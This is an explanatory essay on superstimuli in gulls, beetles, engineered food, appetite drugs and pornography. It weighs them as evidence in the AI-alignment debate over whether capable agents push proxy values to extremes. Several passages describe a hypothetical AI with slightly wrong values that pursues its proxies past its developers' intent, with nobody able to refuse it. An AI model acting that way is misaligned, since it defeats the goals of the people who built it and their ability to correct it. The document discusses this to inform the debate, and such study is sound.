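# Human superstimuli as evidence about whether intelligent agents push proxy values to extremes

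## Superstimuli and the dispute about AI values

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Biologists coined the term in the mid-twentieth century for objects such as a painted rod that gull chicks peck more eagerly than a parent's beak. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later cited superstimuli as evidence about what a capable agent does when its desires only roughly match the purpose behind them.

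Their usual example is a candy bar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about advanced AI, used it in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). Human taste evolved among hunter-gatherers, when a sweet or fatty taste was a fair sign of good food. He argued that a candy bar holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could have eaten, so it matches modern taste buds better than real food does. People can't taste how healthy a food is, so manufacturers have less reason to make the bar healthy than to make it tasty. Taken literally, the claim about concentration goes too far, since honey holds more sugar by weight than most candy bars. But hunter-gatherers did not have a cheap mixture of sugar, fat and salt on sale all year.

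Such a product might be evidence that intelligent agents push imperfect desires to extremes, but most people do not live on candy, which might be evidence of the opposite. The question matters for AI because developers also train their systems on stand-ins for what they want, and nobody can be sure that a system will end up with exactly the values its developers intended.

A *proxy*, such as sweetness, is something an agent wants, or a system measures, that tracked another goal under past conditions. The *original function* of a desire is whatever natural selection favoured it for, which for the desire for sweetness is nutrition. To *maximise* is to look for the option that scores highest, however extreme it is. A diner who maximised sweetness would order a bowl of syrup instead of a dessert. To *satisfice* is to stop searching once an option is good enough, as most diners do when they order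 the first dessert that looks nice.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. If a city pays a bounty for every rat's tail, people may start breeding rats to collect it. *Value fragility* is the thesis that slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, produce a future worth almost nothing. An AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the single best hour a person can have and then replay it forever. The thesis depends largely on the amount of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a process searches for the options that score highest on a given target. Someone picking a snack from a vending machine exerts very little, while a company that tests four hundred recipes exerts much more.

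On LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this dispute takes place, a superstimulus means an invention that satisfies a desire better than anything in the ancestral environment could and also damages survival, reproduction or some other high-level goal. Biologists define it only by the strength of the response. A gull chick that pecks a painted rod for half a minute comes to no harm, so each human case needs separate evidence of harm.

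### The animal experiments

Superstimuli are possible because many innate responses depend on very few features of an object. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen collected evidence for this in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) and called these features sign stimuli. A male stickleback (a small fish) defending its territory attacked crude models with a red belly far more than accurate models without one. The effects of these features also add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a model more often if it is dark, flutters or is close by. A white model that moved past smoothly drew few males, and painting it dark improved it as much as making it flutter. An object could therefore provoke a stronger response than the real thing by having more of these features, even if the two had nothing else in common.

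Tinbergen's best-known subjects were herring gull chicks. The adult has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with beak patches that varied in colour and position, and he counted the pecks. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though textbooks cite the result as a preference for red. Tinbergen blamed a flaw in his method, since he had presented the red model more often than all the others, and he later adjusted his figures to allow for it.

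The discrepancy was discovered by accident. When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind his data sheets and models, which eventually reached Carel ten Cate, another Leiden biologist. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate thought for some time about what to do before publishing. In an essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's successive accounts of when and how he had done the experiment, and of what he had found, moved away from the data.

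Ten Cate's group then ran the experiment again. They first used replicas of the old models and showed the red one more often, as Tinbergen had, and red did not rank first. They next showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen had described doing but never did. Red moved to the top, and the other models kept their order. In the first test, the chicks had seen the red model too often and lost more interest in it than in the others. Tinbergen's guess was therefore about right, though his own experiments had not shown it.

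The red patch is the natural stimulus. In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a superstimulus, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks nothing like a gull's head. They published no statistical test. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, provided one for a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm. She gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks half a minute with each model. The rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, about a quarter more than the 17.1 drawn by a flat card model of an adult head.

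She then took the rod apart. For another 22 chicks she made card heads that each borrowed a single feature from the rod, with these results:

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin beak | 10.5 |
| Head with a long beak | 11.1 |
| Head with a red beak | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the beak | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white rings | 20.9 |

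Here the rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head. The gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks, very close to the 10.5-peck difference between the complete rod and the head. Tinbergen described the same kind of addition in butterflies. The white stripes had the strongest effect, and no gull in this group of species has them.

The size of the effect varies more than the usual retelling suggests. In a further experiment, Ross-Smith showed 22 chicks heads that each had three of the rod's features. The ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. She thinks the chicks pecked harder at everything because that session included so many highly attractive models, and that beyond a certain number of features they were already near their maximum. The same rod therefore drew twice as many pecks as the same head, a quarter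 more, or almost the same number, depending on what else the chicks had seen.

Oversized eggs are the other classic case. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, made about two hundred fake eggs, some giant, some flat, some square, and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, gulls left flat eggs outside the nest and showed little interest in square ones, but did everything they could to retrieve a big one with rounded corners. The account gives no counts. It also oversimplifies by describing the gulls as indifferent to colour, since gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grey eggs in choice tests that Baerends and Drent published in 1982. The gulls' acceptance of strange eggs fits Tinbergen's 1948 report that they will sit on almost any rounded object.

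The Australian jewel beetle is a glossy golden-brown insect about four centimetres long. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that in September 1981, in Dongara, Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with "stubbies", the squat brown beer bottles that drivers threw from their cars. They put four stubbies on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that no beetle left unless they removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles.

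The bottles had the female's colour and shine, and near the base they had small bumps like those on her back. *Beetles on Bottle* (2011), a first-person account of the find, calls them "super females". The name implies that males prefer the bottles to real females, which Gwynne and Rentz hypothesised but did not test. Their experiment compared beer bottles with wine bottles and did not include a live female. KUNC reports that brewers learned their bottles were reducing the beetle population and switched to smooth glass. The redesign story has no other support, and Scientific American reports that nobody had studied the effect on the population.

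### Why a response can peak outside the natural range

Two facts together explain why natural selection can leave an animal with a stronger response to something useless than to the thing that feeds it.

The first is that learning or evolving to tell things apart skews animals' preferences. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* illustrates this with a rat that gets cheese whenever it picks a rectangle over a square. The rat comes to prefer a longer, thinner rectangle to the one it was rewarded for. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. In the standard experiment, which Hanson published in 1959, pigeons got food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and nothing for pecking at a light of a nearby wavelength. When Hanson then tested them on a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at one on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded light. The closer together the two training lights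 were, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained without an unrewarded light showed no shift.

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, give a simple piece of mathematics that reproduces this. Describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli *a* and *b* is the sum of the products of their activations:

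a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Now let s⁺ be the stimulus an animal should respond to and s⁻ the one it should ignore. The response to any new stimulus *s* then rises with

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

Ringed plovers are a good example, because in a 1937 experiment they preferred artificial eggs with black speckles on white to their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. An illustration with invented numbers uses two receptors, one responding to the egg's background and the other to a speckle. The sand of the nest activates both at 0.5. A natural egg is a little lighter than sand and has darker speckles, so it gives 0.6 and 0.3. An egg that differs from the sand twice as much in the same direction gives 0.7 and 0.1. The score d is then −0.05 for the sand, 0 for the natural egg and +0.05 for the exaggerated egg. The exaggerated egg scores higher than the real one, although the bird has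 never seen it, because it is more unlike sand. Further exaggeration in the same direction keeps raising the score until a receptor reaches the end of its range. Here the speckle receptor reaches zero, the darkest possible value, at two and a half times the natural difference. The 1937 experiment tested only one kind of artificial egg, so Ghirlanda and Enquist offer the plover as a provisional case.

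The second fact is that selection acts only on responses that actually occur. A tendency to respond to the wrong object disappears from a species if animals meet the object, respond to it and leave fewer offspring as a result. No jewel beetle met a beer bottle before people made them, so attraction to bottles had never reduced the number of offspring a beetle left. Ross-Smith's review of the theory describes such preferences as hidden until an animal meets a stimulus that brings them out. She is less sure why the gull's hidden preference takes the form it does. Tinbergen and Perdeck had supposed that the rod looks like a parent's beak seen from below. She tested this with a model of the underside of the head, which did no better than the ordinary side view. Her results lean towards an explanation based on food, since newly hatched chicks eat reddish, segmented worms, but she could not rule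 out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

Biologists used to treat peak shift as learned and supernormal stimulation as innate. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed a century of experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found no difference in principle between the two. They also found that when a change rearranges a roughly constant amount of stimulation, as when a light changes colour at the same brightness, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the familiar response. When a change alters the amount of stimulation, as when a sound gets louder, responses often keep rising, so a new stimulus can draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

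Even so, most of the response curves level off or fall at some point. Baerends's gulls preferred ever lighter greys but did not reliably prefer pure white. Ross-Smith's 54 chicks gave her rod 13.3 pecks when it was 1 millimetre thick, 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5, and 15.7 at 12. Ten chicks gave a strip of card with three narrow white stripes 13.6 pecks and a plain red strip beside it 1.0, but stripes all the way along were on the whole no better than three, and most chicks preferred stripes of 3 millimetres to stripes of 6. Repetition also weakens the response, as ten Cate and colleagues found with the overused red model. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift in general as a "directional, but limited" preference. The size of the shift is also hard to predict. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks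 that had learned to separate two very similar colours shifted less than chicks with an easier task, the opposite of what Hanson saw in pigeons.

Both sides of the dispute about AI values can find support in this evidence. An animal's response to a proxy can peak well outside the range where the proxy was useful, and nothing in the animal's makeup warns it when this happens. How far outside depends on the shape of the particular response, and many of the responses biologists have measured peak somewhat outside that range.

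### Who does the optimising

The animal research shows which stimuli produce the strongest response, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent with that response will search for those stimuli. In the gull experiments, biologists found the superstimulus by cutting out model heads with different features and counting the pecks each one received. The chicks only pecked at what they were shown. In the beetle case, nobody searched for a superstimulus, because the bottle was designed to hold beer and attracted beetles by accident.

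The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* argues that humans, unlike gulls, manufacture their own superstimuli, such as sugary drinks and French fries. But this claim combines several kinds of search for superstimuli, which have different targets and different reasons to stop.

One limit on the pull of superstimuli is the person choosing, who also has other goals. Someone in front of a vending machine wants something sweet but also wants to save money, fit into last year's trousers and not feel sick. After one bar, the wish for a second is weaker. People can also see a temptation coming. In a comment below Yudkowsky's essay, one reader says they never bought the online game *World of Warcraft* because they strongly suspected they would become addicted to it. Yudkowsky answers this kind of point in the essay itself, arguing that resistance takes effort and that human willpower evolved to deal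 with the temptations hunter-gatherers met and may work badly against stronger ones.

Sellers competing for customers have a simpler target, which is sales. An extreme product can appear even if no customer wants one, because each firm only needs to be slightly more tempting than its rivals, and the rivals then respond. Yudkowsky guesses that a game 5% more addictive than a competitor's might take half of the competitor's customers. He has no data for the figure, but the mechanism does not depend on it. The incentive to make products more tempting continues past the natural range, and he uses the candy bar as evidence that it also continues past the point where the product harms the customer. He expected the same competition to make video games much worse. Sellers are still limited by customers' ability to pay and their freedom to stop buying.

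The last kind is an algorithm that tunes a product by trying variants and keeping whichever raises a number chosen by a company, such as the minutes people spend watching. It can test far more variants than a team of food scientists could, and it has no target at which it stops. If viewers later regret the time they spent watching, that doesn't affect the search unless someone has built regret into the number.

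Training an AI looks much like the algorithm, because developers adjust the system again and again towards a higher score. The two sides disagree about how the finished system will act on whatever it has come to want. It might be like the person at the vending machine, with many wants that check one another and a point at which it has had enough. In that case the relevant evidence is what ordinary customers do. Or it might be more like the seller, ranking every option on one scale and always having a reason to take the next 5%, in which case the relevant evidence is the product on the shelf. Customers can also refuse to buy from a candy company, whereas an AI much more capable than people might face nobody able to refuse it.

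Some writers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in a 2025 book, expect AIs to push proxy values to extremes. They cite the candy bar as evidence that once people had the technology, they made things that satisfy their evolved desires without serving the function those desires evolved for. They argue that a far more capable AI whose desires were slightly off would do the same with everything within its reach, and that little people care about would survive.

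Their critics infer from the same shop that people mostly stop when they have had enough, even when they have ample means to indulge desires that only roughly fit their original function. If so, an AI with *approximate values*, which are close but not identical to the intended ones, could produce a future that people would be glad to have.

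## Food engineered for taste

A candy bar combines sweetness, fat and salt, and a taste for each helped hunter-gatherers. Sweetness marked ripe fruit and honey, which provide quick energy. A gram of fat holds more than twice as many calories as a gram of sugar, so people who liked fat got more calories from a hunt. The body loses salt in sweat and urine and can't make more, so craving salt helped people replace it. Rich food was seldom plentiful long enough for these cravings to be dangerous.

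Food companies now design products around the same tastes. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, by the journalist Michael Moss (2013), describes a private meeting in April 1999 at which the heads of America's largest food companies discussed obesity. The companies normally competed for what they called "stomach share", the space in customers' stomachs that each could fill with its own products.

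### The bliss point

Part of the industry's method for designing recipes comes from Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher. In Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, he describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking them to rate how sweet each tasted and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose and then fell. The *bliss point* is the amount of sugar at which liking peaks. A company that kept adding sugar beyond it would make its drink less appealing and eventually lose customers.

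Real products have many ingredients, so finding the recipe people like most takes a long search. Moss reports in *10 Food Secrets You Need to Know* that Moskowitz developed a new Dr Pepper flavour by testing 61 slightly different versions of the sweet flavouring in 3,904 tastings. He then used regression, which fits a curve to scattered ratings, to predict the scores of recipes nobody had tasted.

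A toy example with invented numbers shows what such a curve implies. Let *x* be the percentage of sugar in a drink and *L* how much people like it:

L = 20x − x²

Liking peaks at 100 when the drink is 10% sugar. At 20% it is zero, the same as for plain water. The curve is almost flat near the peak, so a drink with 8.45% sugar, about 15% less sugar than the favourite, still scores 97.6.

Dr Pepper's owner, Cadbury, could profit from a flat peak of this kind. According to Moss's article, the ratings for the new soda showed a range of equally good recipes, so the company could use 1.69 millilitres of syrup instead of 2. This cut of about 15% was worth millions of dollars. Cadbury was maximising profit, and its customers' enjoyment mattered only as a means to that, so its best recipe was the cheapest one that people liked as much as any other.

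Moskowitz also found that different groups of tasters have different bliss points, which led Prego to expand from three or four varieties of spaghetti sauce to 37. According to *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, the same person's liking for a food also changes, depending on how much energy the body needs, and falls when the flavour becomes monotonous. Moskowitz denies that the bliss point makes food addictive and says it "just makes it delicious".

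His curve is good evidence that people don't want ever more of an ancestral signal. It is weaker evidence against the idea that someone will push a proxy to its extreme, because the proxy companies optimize is liking, and they search hard for its peak.

### Ice cream and honeyed fat

Yudkowsky used to give ice cream as an example of a superstimulus, saying that nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat. A critic pointed out that this is false. Ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat, whereas honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is nearly pure fat. Mixing three parts honey with seven parts animal fat gives about 25% sugar and 70% fat, with slightly more salt than ice cream. Hunter-gatherers had both ingredients, yet supermarkets sell ice cream and not this mixture. One experiment that adjusted ice cream to suit tasters ended up at about 15% sugar and 15% fat,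 far below the maximum possible for either.

Yudkowsky conceded the point but argued that what people ended up liking depends on details, such as whether the cream is frozen or melted, that hardly anyone could have predicted from human evolutionary history. In their 2025 book, he and Soares imagine aliens who know that humans evolved to crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens predict that we will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and fail to predict ice cream.

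A blogger then bought a jar of bear fat and served it with honey and salt at a writing residency. *And it was surprisingly good* reports that six of the ten or so tasters filled in a survey. The bear fat averaged 8.5 out of 10, and so did ice cream, which they rated from memory. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both a 10. The blogger warned that the tasters had volunteered and might have been enjoying the novelty.

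Yudkowsky replied that if a third of people preferred the bear fat, someone ought to be making money from it. Others answered that bears are very hard to farm. One commenter added that a whole meal of pure fat makes people feel sick, while the fat in cream is dispersed in water and easier to digest. So the aliens might have made a better prediction if they had considered farming and digestion as well as cravings.

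This dispute rules out the claim that people seek the extreme of an ancestral signal. If they did, they would clearly prefer honeyed fat to ice cream. Peak shift doesn't require such an extreme either. The remaining claim is that knowing what shaped a desire doesn't tell you which product will satisfy it best once every product is possible. If AI is similar, developers who knew exactly what they had rewarded might still be surprised by what their system chose. The surprise need not be a disaster, though, since even ice cream, an odd thing for evolution to have led to, provides some nutrition.

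### Sweetness without calories

Sucralose, a sweetener common in diet drinks, is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, but the body absorbs little of it and gets practically no energy from it. A diet soda sweetened with sucralose therefore provides sweetness without the energy that sweetness usually indicates. It is a clear example of people keeping a proxy and dropping its purpose, as some expect AIs to do.

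But manufacturers use sucralose in moderation. They could make a drink many times sweeter than cola at almost no cost, but nobody sells one. They add just enough to match the sweetness of sugar, because people enjoy a drink less once its sweetness passes the bliss point, even if it has no calories.

Many customers also choose sucralose because it has no calories. A sweet berry without energy would have wasted a hungry forager's effort, but it can be useful to someone who already eats too much. In a 2012 trial by de Ruyter and colleagues, 641 Dutch children drank one small can a day for 18 months of a drink sweetened with either sugar or a mixture of sucralose and another sweetener. The children on the sugar-free drink gained 6.4 kilograms on average as they grew, and the others gained 7.4. It is less certain whether sweeteners help over many years, and in 2023 the World Health Organization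 advised against relying on them for weight control. Still, a person who drinks diet soda to stay healthy defeats the original function of sweetness to protect something they care about more.

### What people eat when food is unlimited

A taste test measures how much people like a sip or a bite, but not how much they eat over days. Nutrition researchers have studied that mostly by comparing ultra-processed food with simpler food. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine extracts from foods with additives.

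*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. On both diets, the researchers offered them about 5,400 calories a day, twice what they needed to maintain their weight, and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The researchers matched the two diets' meals for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

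People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. In two weeks they gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 on the other. These are large effects for such a short time, but people also left a lot of food uneaten. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 3,000 calories a day, roughly 9% more than they needed, and their intake fell by about 25 calories each day.

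The participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, though they should have liked the ultra-processed one more if it were a superstimulus for taste. They ate it faster, and its solid food had about 85% more calories per gram than the solid food in the unprocessed diet. Hall had matched the diets' overall calories per gram by dissolving fibre in the drinks, but drinks do little to fill people up. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, compared the meals. The unprocessed meals weighed 57% more because people took a lot of fruit and vegetables, but they contained 719 calories, compared with 830 in the ultra-processed meals.

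Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, UPDATE, described in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They delivered all meals to the homes of 55 London hospital staff who were overweight or obese and already got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Each person was meant to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break between them. Both diets met British healthy-eating guidelines, and again people could eat as much as they liked.

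Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. People often lose a little weight in nutrition studies whatever they eat, so the difference between the diets is more informative than either figure. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ultra-processed food always leads to weight gain. Participants reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet but rated its flavour lower. All ten participants who dropped out partway through a diet were on the minimally processed one.

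Results from other trials vary widely. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* lists a Japanese trial in which nine men ate 813.5 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. Each diet lasted only a week, the men knew which one they were on, and the diets differed a good deal in fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 young men showed no significant difference in calories over three weeks on each diet, though nobody objectively checked what they ate. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on each diet and then ate freely from a buffet. The earlier diet made no overall difference to how much they ate at the buffet, although those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed one.

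### Why people overeat

Hall has since tested two possible causes of overeating, calories per gram and foods nutritionists call hyperpalatable, which exceed fixed thresholds for a pair of ingredients, such as fat and sugar or fat and salt. He thinks the name is misleading because people did not rate meals with more of these foods as more pleasant. Hall (2024) planned four one-week diets. In IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, he reports that people still ate too much on an ultra-processed diet high in both calories per gram and hyperpalatable foods. When he reduced both, the overeating stopped, although 80% of the calories still came from ultra-processed food.

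Eating speed is a third candidate, but the evidence conflicts. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. The diets were equally tasty and had the same calories per gram, but one was made up of foods whose texture made them slower to eat. People consumed 369 fewer calories a day on that diet. In Hall's new trial, however, people ate all four diets at the same speed, and their intake still differed by hundreds of calories a day. Both results could be right if there is more than one way to make people eat more than they need.

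Researchers still dispute whether processing itself does any harm. The University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* in which Forde and two other researchers reviewed five trials. They found only weak support for harm from processing itself and attributed the trials' results to soft texture, high calorie density, saturated fat, salt and a lack of fibre and protein. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods*, the biochemist Jules Griffin objected that soft texture is one of the proposed reasons ultra-processed food leads to overeating. He also noted that large observational studies still link this food to heart disease and early death after adjusting for sugar, salt, saturated fat and fibre.

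Ball (2026), in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?*, repeats another suggestion from the *Science* article, that people eat less unprocessed food in trials because they aren't used to it. That can't easily explain Hall's first trial, where people found both diets equally familiar. The latest evidence suggests that processing itself matters. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal that matched it on a dozen nutritional measures. But a larger rise in insulin after one meal doesn't show that people would gain weight.

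The explanations that have held up best all involve fullness, which is also a proxy. It tracks calories partly through the weight of food in the stomach and the time spent chewing, which were reasonable guides when most food was bulky and tough. Dry, soft food provides more calories for the same weight and chewing time. People do stop eating when they feel full, but a product can change how many calories they eat before then without anyone noticing.

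Food manufacturers can also create a superstimulus by accident, as the makers of the beer bottle that attracted beetles did. Hall says that manufacturers remove water mainly to extend shelf life and keep bacteria from growing, and this concentrates the calories. Competition may then spread the resulting foods, because a food that people eat more of sells more, even if nobody at the company knows why.

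### How far body weight has moved

Dicken and colleagues put the number of overweight or obese people worldwide at three billion, and in Britain nearly two-thirds of adults are overweight or obese. The usual measure is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 25 or more counts as overweight, 30 or more as obese and 40 or more as severely obese. The World Health Organization estimates that 16% of adults worldwide were obese in 2022.

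These thresholds say little about how far the typical person has moved, but the United States has measured its population since the early 1960s:

| US adults | 1960–62 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Obese | 13% | 40% |
| Severely obese | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Average weight of men | 166 lb | 199 lb |

The average man has gained about 33 pounds, or 20%, since 1960. By Hall's rule of thumb, each extra pound takes about 10 extra calories a day to maintain. If the average man is as active as he was in 1960, he now eats about 330 more calories a day, or about one large bagel. That is enough to harm the health of millions of people, but it is a small part of what a man with a full supermarket nearby could eat.

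Severe obesity has grown much faster, from fewer than one adult in a hundred to almost one in ten. This is partly arithmetic, because when a whole population gets heavier, the share above a very high threshold multiplies. But severe obesity also kept rising over the decade to 2023, while overall obesity barely changed. Less physical work and cheaper food contributed too, so engineered taste can't explain the whole increase. Still, the problem with the food supply looks much milder in the average customer than in the heaviest tenth.

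Few people wanted to gain weight. In Gallup's polls, about half of American adults say they would like to lose weight, and about a quarter say they are seriously trying to.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

Until recently, most people who tried to lose weight had to eat less while still feeling hungry. Drugs such as semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Wegovy and Ozempic, reduce hunger by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that makes people feel full. In 2017 Blundell and colleagues reported that 30 people with obesity ate 24% fewer calories on semaglutide than on a placebo when they could eat as much as they wanted. The participants also had fewer cravings and less desire for fatty food while on the drug. In the main trial for weight loss, which Wilding and colleagues published in 2021, people who injected semaglutide weekly for 68 weeks lost an average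 of 14.9% of their weight, against 2.4% on a placebo.

People who take appetite-suppressing drugs are using technology to weaken a desire they do not endorse. This is evidence that technology can narrow the gap between desires and their purpose as well as widen it, since the same economy produces both candy bars and these drugs. But people take the drugs to be healthier, to move more easily or to look better, and hardly anyone takes them to have more descendants. They are bringing their appetite into line with their other desires, which happen to overlap with what natural selection favoured. An AI that could edit its own wants might likewise bring them into line with one another, which would help its developers only if most of those wants were already good.

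The drugs have spread quickly. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 12% of adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug, for weight or for a condition such as diabetes, and 18% said they had taken one at some point. Gallup found that 37% of American adults were obese in 2025, based on self-reported height and weight, down from almost 40% in 2022. The drugs may be part of the reason, though a poll can't show that. Hall expects them to help reverse the rise in diet-related disease as pills replace injections and cheaper generic versions arrive.

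In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that, in the medical records of about 125,000 Americans who had started a GLP-1 drug, 65% of those without diabetes had stopped within a year. People who had lost less weight or had bad stomach trouble were more likely to stop. The drug reduces appetite only while someone is taking it. Wilding's group followed some of their participants for a year after the injections ended, and those participants regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

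## Pornography, contraception and reproduction

Sexual desire is a proxy for reproduction. For most of human history, people who had regular sex usually had children, whether or not they had planned to. Because lust produced babies and tenderness towards babies kept them alive, there was less selection pressure for a strong wish for descendants as such. Pornography now arouses people without a partner, and contraception lets them have sex without conceiving. Unlike semaglutide, which weakens a desire, contraception lets people indulge one while avoiding its original result.

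### Arousal without a partner

Pornography arouses people for much the same reason that a cardboard model of a gull's head makes a gull chick peck. Arousal depends partly on a few visual cues, and a video can supply them without touch, smell or another person's interest. Pornography also supplies variety, and O'Donohue and Geer reported in 1985 that men's arousal faded more when they kept seeing the same erotic slides than when the slides changed. A website can show someone more naked strangers in an evening than a hunter-gatherer would have met in a lifetime. It is less clear whether pornography is a superstimulus in the biologists' sense, which would require it to draw a stronger response than a real partner does. Surveys of how often people watch pornography don't compare those responses.

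Film-makers and websites do most of the optimising of pornography, and much of what they offer is free. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, reported 42 billion visits in 2019, according to *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience*, a study of people trying to give up pornography. The same study cites national surveys in which 76% of Australian men and 41% of Australian women had used pornography in the past year.

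The best British figures come from the National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles (Natsal), which researchers have run about once a decade since 1990. For the latest round, they questioned around 6,700 randomly selected people aged 16 to 59 between September 2022 and January 2024, according to the Science Media Centre's *The sex lives of people in Britain*. Willmoth (2026) reports in *Scientists have been studying Britons' sex lives for more than 30 years* that half of the young women and almost nine in ten of the young men had watched pornography in the past year.

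Frequent use is much less common. In YouGov's *How often do Britons watch porn*, a quarter of men under 30 said they watched pornography every day or most days, as did 13% or 14% of men in their thirties, forties and fifties. No more than 2% of women in any age group said they did.

The largest international study is the International Sex Survey, which 82,243 adults in 42 countries completed online in 2021 and 2022. Bőthe, Nagy and colleagues report in *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* that the median participant used pornography about once a month, for 15 minutes at a time. The sample wasn't representative of any country. About a quarter of the participants lived in Hungary or Poland, 74% had been to college or university, and people willing to spend half an hour answering questions about sex may differ from those who aren't.

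### How researchers measure problematic use

To find out how many people had lost control of their use, Bőthe's team also compared three questionnaires about the previous six months. The longest, the Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale (PPCS), has 18 questions about problems such as needing more pornography for the same satisfaction, feeling agitated without it and failing to cut down. People answer each from 1 ("never") to 7 ("all the time"), and a total of 76 or more, an average slightly above the middle of the scale, classifies them as at risk. The Brief Pornography Screen has five questions, each scored from 0 to 2, and a threshold of 4, which a person can reach by answering "occasionally" to four of them.

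| Questionnaire | Threshold | All at risk | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCS, 18 questions | 76 of 126 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| PPCS, 6 questions | 20 of 42 | 9.8% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Brief Pornography Screen | 4 of 10 | 16.6% | 28.9% | 7.0% |

The rate among the same people is therefore 3% or 17%, depending on the questionnaire. The short screen is deliberately broad so that clinicians can examine anyone who might have a problem, and no questionnaire can diagnose a disorder by itself. Rates on the long scale ranged from 1.0% in Italy to 16.7% in Algeria, but the Algerian figure is four people out of 24, and the ranking of countries means little when the samples are so uneven.

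Estimates also depend on who is counted. In *Arabic Validation of the Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale*, 21.8% of the Egyptian users were at risk, but the researchers counted only people who watched at least once a week. *Is Compulsive Sexual Behavior Different in Women Compared to Men?* cites a nationally representative survey of 2,325 Americans in which 8.6% reported serious distress or impairment from hard-to-control sexual urges or behaviour of any kind.

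The people at risk on the long scale typically watched pornography four or five times a week for half an hour each time. They watched a little over two hours a week, while the median participant watched a quarter of an hour a month. About half of the people at risk said they hadn't sought treatment because they had no problem with pornography or didn't think the problem was serious. Another 10% had sought treatment, and many of the rest had been too embarrassed, hadn't known where to go or couldn't afford it.

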